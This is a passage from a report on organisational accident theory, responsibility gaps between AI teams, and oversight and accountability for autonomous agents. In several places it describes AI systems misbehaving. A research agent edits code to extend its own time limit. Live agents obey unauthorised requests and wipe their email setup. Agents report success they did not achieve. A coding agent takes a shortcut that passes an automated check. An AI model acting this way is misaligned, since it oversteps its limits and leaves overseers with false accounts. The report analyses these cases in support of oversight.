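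Leveson gives particular attention to processes with more than one controller. Gaps often appear where two areas of responsibility meet. At one iron and steel plant, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stopped working. Nobody repaired it because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to do so. In another case, errors in a software tape caused a launch rocket to fail to put a Milstar satellite into its proper orbit. Investigators found that nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because everyone had assumed that someone else was doing it.

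Conflicts can also arise where two controllers share the same task. Before an Airbus A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore, the pilot switched off his flight director, a system that guides the crew, and assumed that the co-pilot would do the same. The co-pilot did not, so the aircraft entered a descent mode the pilot did not expect. In a study of the steel industry, Jacques Leplat found that 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared work, although these were a small percentage of all work areas. This is the most direct evidence here that accidents cluster between teams, but it comes from one old industry and may not carry over to software.

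The radar plane over Iraq had the same problem. Its surveillance staff said they were responsible for aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the other controllers thought surveillance was tracking unidentified aircraft everywhere. The Army's helicopters and the Air Force's jets also had separate chains of command, which met only at a senior commander. In 1991 the military had abolished the post that coordinated them and created no other channel. The F-15 pilots had never received the helicopters' flight schedules. The commander believed that all pilots received them, because he flew with an F-16 squadron whose head had made a special effort to get them.

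Faverge, whom Leveson also cites, suggested that such problems grow with the number of management levels between the workers and their first common manager. A company can count these levels on its organization chart. If the data, platform and product teams share only a senior executive, a small disagreement about who maintains a document is unlikely to reach anyone who can settle it.

### Whether another review layer helps

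Perrow's pessimism prompted rival research into organizations that do dangerous work with few accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and others studied what they called high-reliability organizations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. As Reason summarizes their findings, these organizations constantly think about failure, rehearse for it and treat a small fault as a sign of wider trouble. Routine decisions follow the ordinary hierarchy, but in an emergency control moves to the experts on the spot. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. The organizations also use a lot of redundancy. On a carrier, for example, at least three people control the setting of the equipment that stops a landing aircraft, and a more senior officer oversees them.

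Suppose an AI company responds to a near miss by adding two more review committees. High-reliability research suggests this should reduce failures if the reviewers know the system well, expect trouble and can stop a release themselves. Perrow's theory predicts much less benefit and possibly some harm, because more reviewers create more handovers and more ways for their decisions to interact, and people who feel protected may take greater risks.

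Perrow gives examples of safeguards that caused trouble. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. According to the publisher's summary of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown at Chernobyl. *Challenger* had a backup O-ring, which according to Dulac and colleagues helped convince managers that a cold launch would be safe. The failure of the primary seal then led to the failure of the backup.

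Dulac and colleagues think the two camps are largely arguing about different systems. Air traffic control is safe partly because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart, which makes it loosely coupled. Researchers visited the aircraft carrier in peacetime, when crews could delay or cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. LaPorte and a co-author wrote that people in these organizations knew almost everything technical about their work. Redundancy can protect a system like that against a single broken part, but it does little when all the parts work and the combination is unsafe.

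They also think Perrow gives up too soon, because he treats redundancy as almost the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or make a dangerous action physically impossible. Leveson favours this approach in her own work, so the paper is not neutral, but its argument fits the retailer's case. A payment system that refused refunds on old orders would have helped much more than a fourth committee. If a firm can't build such a barrier, the earlier arithmetic suggests choosing a reviewer who has different information from the others, and the carrier research suggests giving that reviewer the power to say no.

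Some evidence supports Perrow. Scott Sagan compared both theories with accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability account weaker. Wolf and Berniker measured complexity and coupling at chemical plants, and their results also supported Perrow. This report takes both findings from Perrow's own summary of the field, and neither study tested what happens when an organization adds a review layer.

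### Explaining accidents afterwards

A common criticism of the Swiss cheese model is that it explains every accident once it has happened. Investigators can always find a few defences that failed, but it is much harder to predict which of a firm's many known weaknesses will combine to cause an accident, or when.

Perrow describes a version of this problem in accident investigations. If investigators find conditions A and B at a plant after an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody examines the plants that had both and ran safely. The difference may be some condition C that nobody noticed. Government inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a chemical accident there. After the accident they returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company.

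Leveson makes a similar point about causes using the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia. Before the crash, a pilot who wanted a radio beacon called Rozo typed "R" into the flight computer, which selected a different beacon near Bogotá. She lists seven plausible explanations, including a hurried crew, confusing software, poor training and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. When investigators stop at one explanation, their choice may depend more on who they are than on what happened in the crash.

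This criticism also applies to the other theories. Perrow can attribute a long run without accidents to luck, and high-reliability researchers can say that an organization that had an accident was never reliable. Reason's best reply is that anyone who looks can see latent conditions before an accident. An outdated policy in a document store is a fault whether or not a customer finds it, and a company can remove it without predicting the exact accident it would have caused.

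### Applying this research to AI agents

Some writers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews evidence from several fields and argues that an unclear division of tasks between people and AI can lead to worse failures later. The paper's model of how one problem leads to another still needs testing.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, considers a proposal to make AI agents the first responders when a company's software breaks. Hochstein compares such agents to the automatic controls in an aircraft or a power plant. They would probably fix many routine faults, but if they didn't understand a fault, they might keep trying repairs that made it worse before anyone called a person. Engineers would then have to understand both the original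 fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making more. In Leveson's terms, people and agents would be controlling the same process without knowing each other's intentions. This is a forecast, but Hochstein had reason to take it seriously, having just watched OpenAI's talk about how its agents had caused security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Lessons from aviation and nuclear power apply only partly to AI systems. Aircraft carriers have had only a few major technical changes in about 75 years, so their crews can learn one system thoroughly and pass the knowledge on. An AI agent can change from week to week, so a team may have rehearsed for failures in a version that is no longer in use. Fast releases also leave less time for the thorough hazard analysis that Leveson recommends. In 2004, she was already worried that new technologies were reaching the market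 in two or three years.

Software also has some advantages over a reactor. A company can run an agent thousands of times in a test environment, keep a record of every action and often restore an earlier version within minutes. These advantages matter less if the test environment leaves out the real payment system, or if the agent has already sent the money.

The difference in how failures are investigated may be harder to overcome. After *Columbia* broke up, NASA's contingency plan automatically activated an investigation board. The board later added members from outside the government and examined NASA's management as well as the damaged wing. Vaughan could study *Challenger* in the National Archives because a federal commission had collected the documents. Few AI failures lead to an inquiry with such access. Outsiders usually rely on what the company chooses to publish, which may describe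 in detail what the agent did without explaining which team knew about the danger or why its warning went no further.

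## What goes missing between data, platform and product teams

Interviews with people who build AI systems can reveal some of what companies leave out of their public accounts, because researchers promise participants anonymity. Three interview studies from 2021 and 2022 examined what gets lost when one team hands off its work to another. All three predate ChatGPT, so they describe an earlier kind of AI work. Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm much of what they found and revise some of it.

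### Why firms divide the work

Software engineers have built large systems from modules since the 1970s. A module is a self-contained part that people can use without knowing how it works inside, as long as they know its interface, meaning what to give it and what it returns. This lets specialists in speech or payments work only on their own part, and lets a firm use one model in many products. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, modularity means that no single person or organization has to understand or control every part.

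Modularity has technical benefits, but they are limited. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, cite research suggesting that modular software needs fewer repairs and is easier to repair. They also cite studies that found that too many small modules can cause errors, perhaps where the modules connect.

To learn how this way of working affects developers' sense of responsibility for preventing harm, Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects. The participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the chain. A developer of translation software would not take full responsibility for the open-source framework underneath it, and thought the client who deployed the finished service was ultimately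 responsible. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence customers was relieved that programme managers, not engineers, dealt with those customers.

To Widder and Nafus, the translation developer seemed to be stating facts about the job rather than making excuses. Their sample is small and includes only one woman, and such interviews can't show how often these attitudes lead to harm. Even so, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites the study for the claim that people take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

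### An assumption goes unwritten

Ownership often starts to become unclear when one team relies on an assumption it has never told another team. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 45 people at 28 organizations, from start-ups to large technology companies, and compares their answers with 61 earlier papers. Many of these organizations had a product team and a separate "model team", which did part of what a platform team does today.

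Arguments about training data were the most common problem. Model teams usually told data teams what they needed in conversation and wrote little of it down. One participant said that data collectors did not always get an overview of the project. Another said that labelling companies given the same unclear specification produced very different labels. Other teams changed data sources without announcing it. Teams could also use the same word differently. Data scientists may use "performance" to mean accuracy, while software engineers often take it to mean speed. The researchers interviewed few managers and no dedicated data specialists, so the data teams' side of these arguments is largely missing.

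For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues at Google (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes uses such as cancer detection. They coined the term "data cascade" for a series of events in which a problem with data causes growing trouble later in a project. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. The researchers identified four main causes of cascades.

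| Cause of the cascade | Practitioners who reported it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real conditions differed from the training data | 54.7% | A camera moved slightly and the system stopped detecting traffic violations |
| Developers lacked expertise in the field | 43.4% | The data behind a model of poaching locations left out most attacks |
| Partners had little incentive to collect good data | 32.1% | Field workers forgot to reset a GPS app, which recorded hourly instead of every five minutes |
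| Organizations documented their data poorly | 20.8% | Collaborators changed a data format, and a medical robotics team lost four months of data |

Recording small details during data collection can prevent a large loss of data. One aquaculture team had a rare chance to collect data in a Nordic ocean, so it planned the work and took detailed notes. When a fault turned up later, a note of when the team had stopped for lunch helped it save a large part of the dataset.

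The percentages come from participants' own accounts and show how many people had encountered a problem, not how many projects failed because of it. Participants also described cascades as hard to notice, and some cascades took two or three years to appear, so people who had not reported one may not have found it yet.

*Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026) reports the same pattern but suggests a different explanation, based on interviews with 16 practitioners at nine organizations between April and June 2026. The 2021 study mostly blamed the low status of data work, whereas the 2026 study found that data faults spread even where development practices were mature. Once a model has learned from faulty data, engineers can no longer inspect the fault separately from the model's behaviour. Each team could account for its own source, model or check,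 but no role covered the links between them, so a fault could pass through several stages that all looked correct. Nine of the 16 participants worked on cars and other safety-critical systems, and their experience may not carry over to an agent that handles refunds.

The data team at the kitchen appliance retailer assumed, but never wrote down, that a person would read the old refund policy and check which purchases it covered. That assumption was reasonable until an AI agent was reading the policy instead.

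### A component gets a new job

A component may depend on conditions that nobody mentions because they have always held. The retailer's broad refund permission was safe only while the people using it knew the refund policy. That safeguard disappeared when the platform team gave the permission, unchanged, to an agent.

Teams reuse data in the same way. One of Gopinath and colleagues' participants said the team's data "was not created for how we use it". In the 2021 study, a clean-energy team trained a model on satellite data from the north-eastern United States, but could not use the model at the intended site, where the terrain, clouds and pollution differed.

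Data can also look thorough while missing the cases that matter most for a new purpose. A product owner who worked with vehicle data had data on 10,000 crashes, but the most severe crashes had destroyed the recording equipment. By the product owner's estimate, the missing crashes were 10% of the total but 95% of the fatal ones. The remaining data might be good for studying minor collisions, but it would mislead a team that wanted to prevent deaths.

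Such limits are even harder to learn about when the component comes from another company. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or may not realize that they have created a risk. A risk may also arise only when components from several suppliers interact. Asking each supplier for more documents would not reveal such a risk, because none of them knows about it.

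Suppliers can still make some kinds of reuse harder. One of Widder and Nafus's participants described a team whose software could detect faces. The team removed parts that would have made it too easy to turn the software into a system for identifying people. Someone determined could still train a model to identify people, but would have to do more of the work alone.

### Each team tests its own part

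Model teams in the 2021 collaboration study often considered their work finished once the model was accurate enough on test data. They rarely received requirements for anything else except privacy and security, and several said they were not responsible for the quality of the product. At several organizations, the product team had not planned to test the whole system either. Other product teams left the testing to a quality-assurance team that had never tested a machine-learning product. Only 11 of the 28 organizations collected any data on how their systems behaved in use, and the model team could not always see that data.

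Every part of the refund agent could have passed its own test. Only a test that compared the payment with the policy for that purchase would have caught the problem.

*Measuring Agents in Production* found that 74% of production agents depended mainly on human evaluation. A person can judge a whole task, whereas an accuracy score may cover only one component. But someone who read only the refund agent's polite replies would have seen nothing wrong.

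*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) describes a later study in which Nahar and others used 26 interviews and 332 survey responses to identify 19 emerging solutions for testing products built on language models. One is to have another model judge the results. Gopinath and colleagues describe a weakness in a similar practice. An engineer used a model to find mistakes in a set of labels too large for people to check. The model had learned from labels of the same kind, so it could miss the same mistakes as the people who wrote the labels.

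Some failures become visible only when teams combine their measurements. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes cases where one team tracks a model's accuracy while another tracks whether users return. Accuracy may stay high while the product gets worse for its users. The paper proposes monitoring model quality alongside the variety of the system's outputs, but leaves open how teams should share ownership of any gap between the two. Its experiments used public datasets, so they don't show how well this works inside a company.

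### An approval covers less than people think

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. In earlier research, engineers and ethicists had described product managers as the people who decide whether ethical concerns affect a product. The managers in this study saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. If each group thinks someone else decides, a concern can move up the company without reaching anyone who feels responsible for it.

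Some managers assumed that other teams had already dealt with responsible AI. One said, "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". This assumption was most common at larger firms with more specialized teams. It seems reasonable, because specialist reviews are meant to be relied on, but it causes problems when people rely on a review for something the reviewer never examined. If a security reviewer at the retailer had approved the agent's credential after checking that outsiders could not steal it, a product manager might easily have taken the approval to mean that the agent could safely issue refunds.

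Widder and Nafus found that the person who completes a review may also lack the knowledge it requires. One engineer had to answer questions about secure data storage that only the IT department could answer. Another participant, who studied users and talked to customers, thought this experience would be valuable in an ethics assessment, but software engineers usually filled in the form. At one company, a contractor wrote the first model card, a short document describing a model's intended uses and limitations. A manager who later sees the completed form cannot easily tell which answers were guesses.

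In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said that they or their teams were unclear about what responsibility looked like, and 19.8% had taken none of the eight responsible-AI measures listed. Only 14.2% had done adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The survey did not measure how many managers assumed that someone else had approved a product.

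Respondents whose firms had a policy on generative AI had 14.44 times the odds of reporting adversarial testing, which is not the same as being 14 times as likely to report it. If 5% of respondents without a policy reported such testing, the ratio would imply about 43% of those with one did, or roughly nine times the share. The policy may not be the cause, since firms that take risk seriously probably both write policies and run tests. The answers were also self-reported, fewer than half of the respondents called themselves product managers, and Google funded the research.

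### The people who see the harm cannot change its cause

When a fault causes harm, the people who notice it may not be able to correct it. In the wildlife project, rangers on patrol told the developers that the model had predicted the wrong poaching locations. The rangers knew where poachers went, but they did not control the data or the model. They also had few people to spare, so following the predictions could have left other areas open to poachers.

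Data collectors may have little reason to fix a problem even when they can. A community health worker in India said that collecting good data had never raised their salary of 3,000 rupees a month. In the collaboration study, one team asked its company's data warehouse for help. The warehouse staff could have supplied the data, but they put other work first because nobody could easily show how the project would improve profits.

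Sometimes nobody can tell what caused a failure. An engineer in the 2026 interviews called this the "pixel to torque" problem. When a car turns the wrong way, the fault may lie in the camera image, the training data or the model. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) makes a similar point that when work is spread across companies without good records, it is hard to find the original failure or the party able to repair it, and each company can plausibly blame another.

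Dividing up work can also hide a harm from everyone except one person. A client asked a computer-vision company to track objects in a garment factory. One developer watched the training videos and realized the system would monitor people who worked from six in the morning until nine at night and count their breaks as doing nothing. Her team quietly gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Widder and Nafus suggest that she may have been the only person who looked at the videos. The outcome depended on her seeing the videos and on her colleagues sharing her discomfort, and she had no formal way to raise the concern.

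### What contracts, documents and tests can restore

An interface contract is a written agreement about what one team's component provides and what other teams may rely on. Software engineers already use them, but Nahar and colleagues found surprisingly few for data. They recommend that teams agree in writing on the quantity and quality of data, especially when they can't work closely together, and check automatically for changes. For the refund agent, a simple contract might look like this.

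| Team | What it tells the others | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which purchases each policy covers, and when the policy expires | The search leaves out expired policies |
| Platform | The refund permission does not check purchase dates | An alert goes out when refunds are unusually frequent |
| Product | The agent will act on these policies and pay without human approval | Data and platform teams review any change to this |

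The product team's statement may be the most valuable, because the data team would have learned from it that software was going to pay customers based on the team's documents. Nobody needs to understand the whole system to write this contract, so the teams keep most of the benefits of modular work.

Documentation also needs to describe the system as a whole. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends separate documents for the system and its components, with the relevant owner approving each one and the firm tracking changes. A product manager interviewed by Smith and colleagues described a tool that does some of this. It records each request for data, how the data was collected and any licence terms. Each approved request receives a number that goes into the product's record, so security or compliance staff can look up what the company approved.

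Documents are much less useful when teams write them once to pass a review. Widder and Nafus suggest letting each team or company add to a model card as it learns about new problems, so that knowledge from later stages also reaches people who use the model elsewhere. But better documents would not have prevented most of the cascades that Sambasivan and colleagues recorded. Poor documentation was the least common of the four causes, and documentation can't prevent physical problems such as a camera moving in the wind.

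A test of the whole system can catch some of what documents miss. The retailer could have asked a test version of the agent to refund a recent purchase, made 70 days earlier, and stopped the release if the agent paid. Someone who knew the current policy would have needed to set the correct answer, because a tester relying on the old policy would have marked the payment as a success. The retailer would also have needed to repeat the test whenever any team changed its part.

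There is very little evidence on how much any of this helps. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement. Its method matches what an AI system does with the people who oversee it, looks for places where responsibility is missing or unclear, and turns each one into a written requirement for human oversight. Experts rated the resulting documents higher on average than documents from a standard method on six of seven quality measures, with the largest gains in consistency and traceability. Most participants were students, and the researchers did not test the method on real industrial projects. The result suggests that teams can learn to write better requirements, but it does not show whether this reduces failures. Nahar and colleagues did not measure the effect of the contracts they recommend either, although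 organizations that had set up monitoring strongly endorsed it.

A contract also can't include an assumption that nobody has noticed. To find such assumptions, teams have to discuss how they expect to use each other's work, which takes time. Widder and Nafus describe an extreme case in which a project gave up on modular development and designed a patient intake form with community health workers in North Carolina. The work took 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of less frequent ones. Few companies would do this for every hand-off between teams, but companies could hold a few such meetings about the hand-offs where a wrong assumption could be expensive or hurt someone.

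## What changes when the system can act by itself

Written agreements between teams work best when everyone knows in advance how one component will use another. With an AI agent, some of this is unknown until the agent is running. Its next action depends on its model, instructions, tools and permissions, which different teams supply. It also depends on what the agent has just read, such as an email or a web page, which a stranger may have written. Each team can approve its own contribution without seeing the action that results.

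Nobody could review every possible action beforehand. An agent with ten tools that takes five steps can use them in 100,000 different sequences (10⁵), not counting the different inputs it could give each tool. Reviewers therefore have to approve tools and rules instead of individual actions.

Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), write that a user who lets a system act by itself delegates discretion as well as action, because the system also decides how to do the task. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, a system for automating research that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A time limit and permission to edit code are both ordinary, but together they let the system loosen its own limit.

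### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat channels, file storage and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and some attacks that failed.

In one case, a researcher with no authority over an agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested resetting its email account, and did so once the researcher agreed. This wiped the agent's email setup, which its owner had to reinstall. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website.

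Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lay with the researcher who made the request, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers whose software allowed unrestricted commands, or the provider of a model that complied under pressure, but they leave the question open. In a company, the platform team would probably be responsible for the missing tool and the broad access, while the product team would have failed to specify whose requests the agent should follow.

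Other agents had similar trouble telling a harmful request from a harmless one. One refused to give out a Social Security number but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. Some did better, refusing to forge an email's sender or to follow instructions hidden in an image, and one warned another agent about a researcher's suspicious requests.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers were trying to cause them, the software was at an early stage, and the agents had far wider permissions than IMDA recommends.

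### Shared credentials and chains of agents

After a failure, a company first has to find out which agent or person acted. Suppose the kitchen appliance retailer's refund agent, a second agent that handles exchanges and forty support workers all use one payment credential. The payment log will show that a valid user paid $150, but not which agent or worker it was. Giving each agent its own identity would solve this and let the platform team shut off one agent without stopping everyone else.

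The company also has to know on whose behalf the agent acted. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiment, each agent had written instructions naming its owner, but the model could not verify who was writing to it. Two agents received an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's email and chat accounts. They rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by sending a question to the owner's chat account, which an impostor would also have answered. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, though it added almost nothing because, like the layered checks, both agents relied on the same assumption.

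Tracing becomes harder when agents pass work to one another. In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan considers an agent that gives part of a task to another company's agent, which then calls on an agent from a third company. The first agent may choose the others while it is running, in which case no person selected the combination. The company that deployed the first agent may not know which other agents took part.

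Since January 2026, California law has barred anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system from arguing in their defense that it acted autonomously. Srinivasan points out that this doesn't settle which of the three companies should be held accountable, and proposes recording at every handoff which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. This is a legal argument, not a survey of how companies keep logs, but the proposed record would also help a firm whose own teams run several agents.

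### Approvals that come faster than people can read

Many companies try to keep control by having a person approve important actions. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that this stops working once agents produce decisions faster than people can understand them. Their main example is software development, where agents write code changes, automated tests check them and a person approves them.

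Their argument depends on two definitions. Authority is the formal right to trigger a decision with irreversible or binding effects, which is close to a decision right. Verification capacity is the ability to understand, in the time available, what the decision is based on, what it will do and how it could fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. A "responsibility vacuum" exists when a decision is carried out but nobody had both the authority to trigger it and the capacity to verify it.

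Romanchuk and Bondar compare the rate at which decisions arrive with the rate at which people can properly verify them. As long as decisions arrive no faster than people can verify them, the person who approves a decision can also understand it. Above that rate, reviewers have less time for each decision. At some multiple of it, they have too little time to understand anything and approve whatever has passed the tests. The company's records look the same whether or not anyone read the change.

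In an invented example, six reviewers each have five hours a day to review changes, or 1,800 minutes in total. A typical change takes 20 minutes to understand, so H, the number of changes they can understand in a day, is 90.

| Changes per day (G) | Minutes available for each | Share the reviewers could read properly |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 100% |
| 90 | 20 | 100% |
| 180 | 10 | 50% |
| 360 | 5 | 25% |
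| 900 | 2 | 10% |

If understanding a change takes at least 10 minutes, τ is 2, and the company can meaningfully review every change only up to 180 a day. It would need 60 reviewers to read all 900 properly. Even with a tool that halved the reading time, the reviewers could read only a fifth of the changes.

Romanchuk and Bondar think that adding more automated tests makes matters worse. They argue that busy reviewers look at test results because these are quicker to read than code, and over time lose the habit of examining the code. The agent itself may also write some of the "tests passed" messages, and the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study sometimes reported success when they had failed. But Romanchuk and Bondar do not measure whether reviewers' habits change in this way, and they overlook automatic checks that remove the need for a decision, such as a payment system that refuses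 late refunds.

Romanchuk and Bondar offer companies three choices. A company can limit the number of changes, to 90 a day in the example. It can make someone answerable for a whole batch or system instead of each change. Or it can let the system act without individual approval and treat the results as the organization's liability. They admit that this last choice accepts the vacuum without filling it.

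The second choice would work well for small, reversible faults. Suppose 18 of the 900 changes (2%) are faulty and the reviewers carefully read 90 changes chosen at random. There is about an 85% chance that they read at least one faulty change, so the owner would probably learn of the problem that day. But on average about 16 of the 18 would still go live. For more dangerous faults, the company could sort changes by risk. If 80 of the 900 affect payments or customer data, the team can read all 80 in under 27 of its 30 available hours. This works only if the sorting is accurate, and it might well have rated the retailer's small refunds as low risk.

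The conclusion follows almost by definition from the argument's five premises: agents can outpace reviewers, a person must formally approve, authority attaches to each decision, nobody owns the batch, and managers favour speed. Romanchuk and Bondar call their examples schematic, and they measured no real firm. The premises about speed seem realistic for companies that use many coding agents. The premise that nobody owns the batch is false at some firms, such as PwC Singapore, where a named owner answers for each use of an agent.

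A company also chooses how many agents to run and how many reviewers to employ. By Thompson's reasoning, whoever made that choice is hard to excuse, because mistakes by overworked reviewers are foreseeable. A manager who allowed only two minutes to review a change may deserve much more blame for a bad one than the reviewer who approved it.

### A theorem about feedback loops

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make a stronger claim, which doesn't depend on how busy people are. They argue that for some groups of people and agents, no division of responsibility can meet four basic conditions:

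- Anyone who receives a share of responsibility must have helped cause the outcome.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability they could have given the outcome, knowing what they knew and did.
- At least one share must be more than trivial.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The result applies only to systems with a feedback loop that includes at least one person and one AI agent. For instance, a doctor might correct a diagnostic model, which then changes its next suggestion to the doctor. Each agent's autonomy score in such a loop is the product of two fractions. One measures how often the agent takes actions its supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If the smallest loop has n members and every agent scores above 1 − 1/n, the four conditions conflict. For a loop of three, this threshold is about 0.667.

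The proof considers an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so outsiders receive no share of the accountability. The more autonomous the agents are, the less anyone in the loop can predict. According to the paper, if the lowest autonomy score is Λ, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of three with a score of 0.7, each member's share is at most 0.3, so the three shares total at most 0.9 and at least 0.1 is assigned to nobody.

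Tibebu and Shemtaga work through two invented cases with loops. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a trading firm 0.621, both below the 0.667 threshold. In a third case, officials review AI drafts and nothing flows back to the AI, so the theorem doesn't apply. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 artificial groups, all of which behaved as the theorem predicts. They acknowledge that this checks whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real organizations.

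The second condition is the hardest to accept. Under it, a drunk driver who had a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone on the way home could bear at most 0.1% of the responsibility for a death. Shares of responsibility for a rare accident would usually add up to far less than 100%, even if no AI were involved. The paper avoids this result by assuming that, below the threshold, the members' probabilities add up to at least 100%. The inference from autonomy to limited foresight is also doubtful, since someone who knows nothing about an agent's choices can still predict an outcome that happens nearly every time.

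The model also leaves out the managers who designed the loop or granted an agent its permissions, the people a firm would most want to question. It treats the loop's rules as fixed, so these managers count as having no effect on the outcome. Yet it assigns responsibility to software. In the hospital loop, which has two AI models and a doctor, the AI models would get two-thirds of the responsibility if all three had equal foresight, though they can't give a board an explanation or be dismissed. Accountability in Bovens's sense also needn't add up to 100%, because two managers can each owe a full explanation.

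The theorem therefore rests on definitions that few firms would adopt, and it doesn't show that real companies will be unable to hold anyone accountable. Tibebu and Shemtaga more usefully offer the practical suggestion of keeping agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses while a decision is under way, which would at least make the agents' behaviour easier to predict.

### What it takes to oversee an agent

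During fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh observed scientists testing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks and trying to check the agents' work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

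This supports Romanchuk and Bondar's concern about proxy signals, but another case from the laboratory shows that a good signal can save reviewers a lot of time. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher drew a simple graph of their positions and could see at once that something was wrong if the lines didn't alternate. But the graph couldn't reveal every fault. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that mixed them up could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looked plausible.

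Passi and Singh argue that people need to know what an agent can do, see clearly what it is doing, control its limits, and be able to intervene in time. They found that builders tend to provide a way to intervene, such as a pause button, but neglect the first two needs. A complete record isn't enough either, because it can take too long to read. In an earlier study they cite, a team of five agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading these at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, longer than the invented reviewers needed for a whole change.

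They recommend that companies decide in advance who can stop an agent, revoke its credentials or make it repeat a task, and give those people enough time and training. Otherwise the person supervising the agent may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a failure they could not prevent. The laboratory cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often. The scientists were looking for mistakes, so people in a busy office would probably miss more.

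### Finding the step that went wrong

A trace is a record of an agent's run, including its messages, its use of tools and the results. Because traces are long, researchers have tried using AI models to read them and identify which agent and step caused a failure, a task they call automated failure attribution.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first standard test, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled each failure with the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Labelling took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and found the exact step in 14.2%.

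Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps relied on earlier ones, then follows suspicious steps forwards and backwards. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) has a model explore a similar map, checking the original log as it goes.

| Method and test | Right agent | Exact step |
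|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues, computer-designed teams in Who&When | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, human-designed team in Who&When | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, sample from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

On the full original test, the best current method finds the exact step of the labelled mistake 52.7% of the time. It comes within three steps 71.7% of the time, which could still save an engineer a lot of reading.

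The much higher scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the test's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the correct answer certain, but real failures rarely have such a clear cause. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found clues in Who&When Pro that can reveal the answer. Even the original test may be too simple. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can gain accuracy by using the positions where labelled steps tend to occur, and cites studies that question whether a failure usually has a single faulty step.

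### Who must answer for the step

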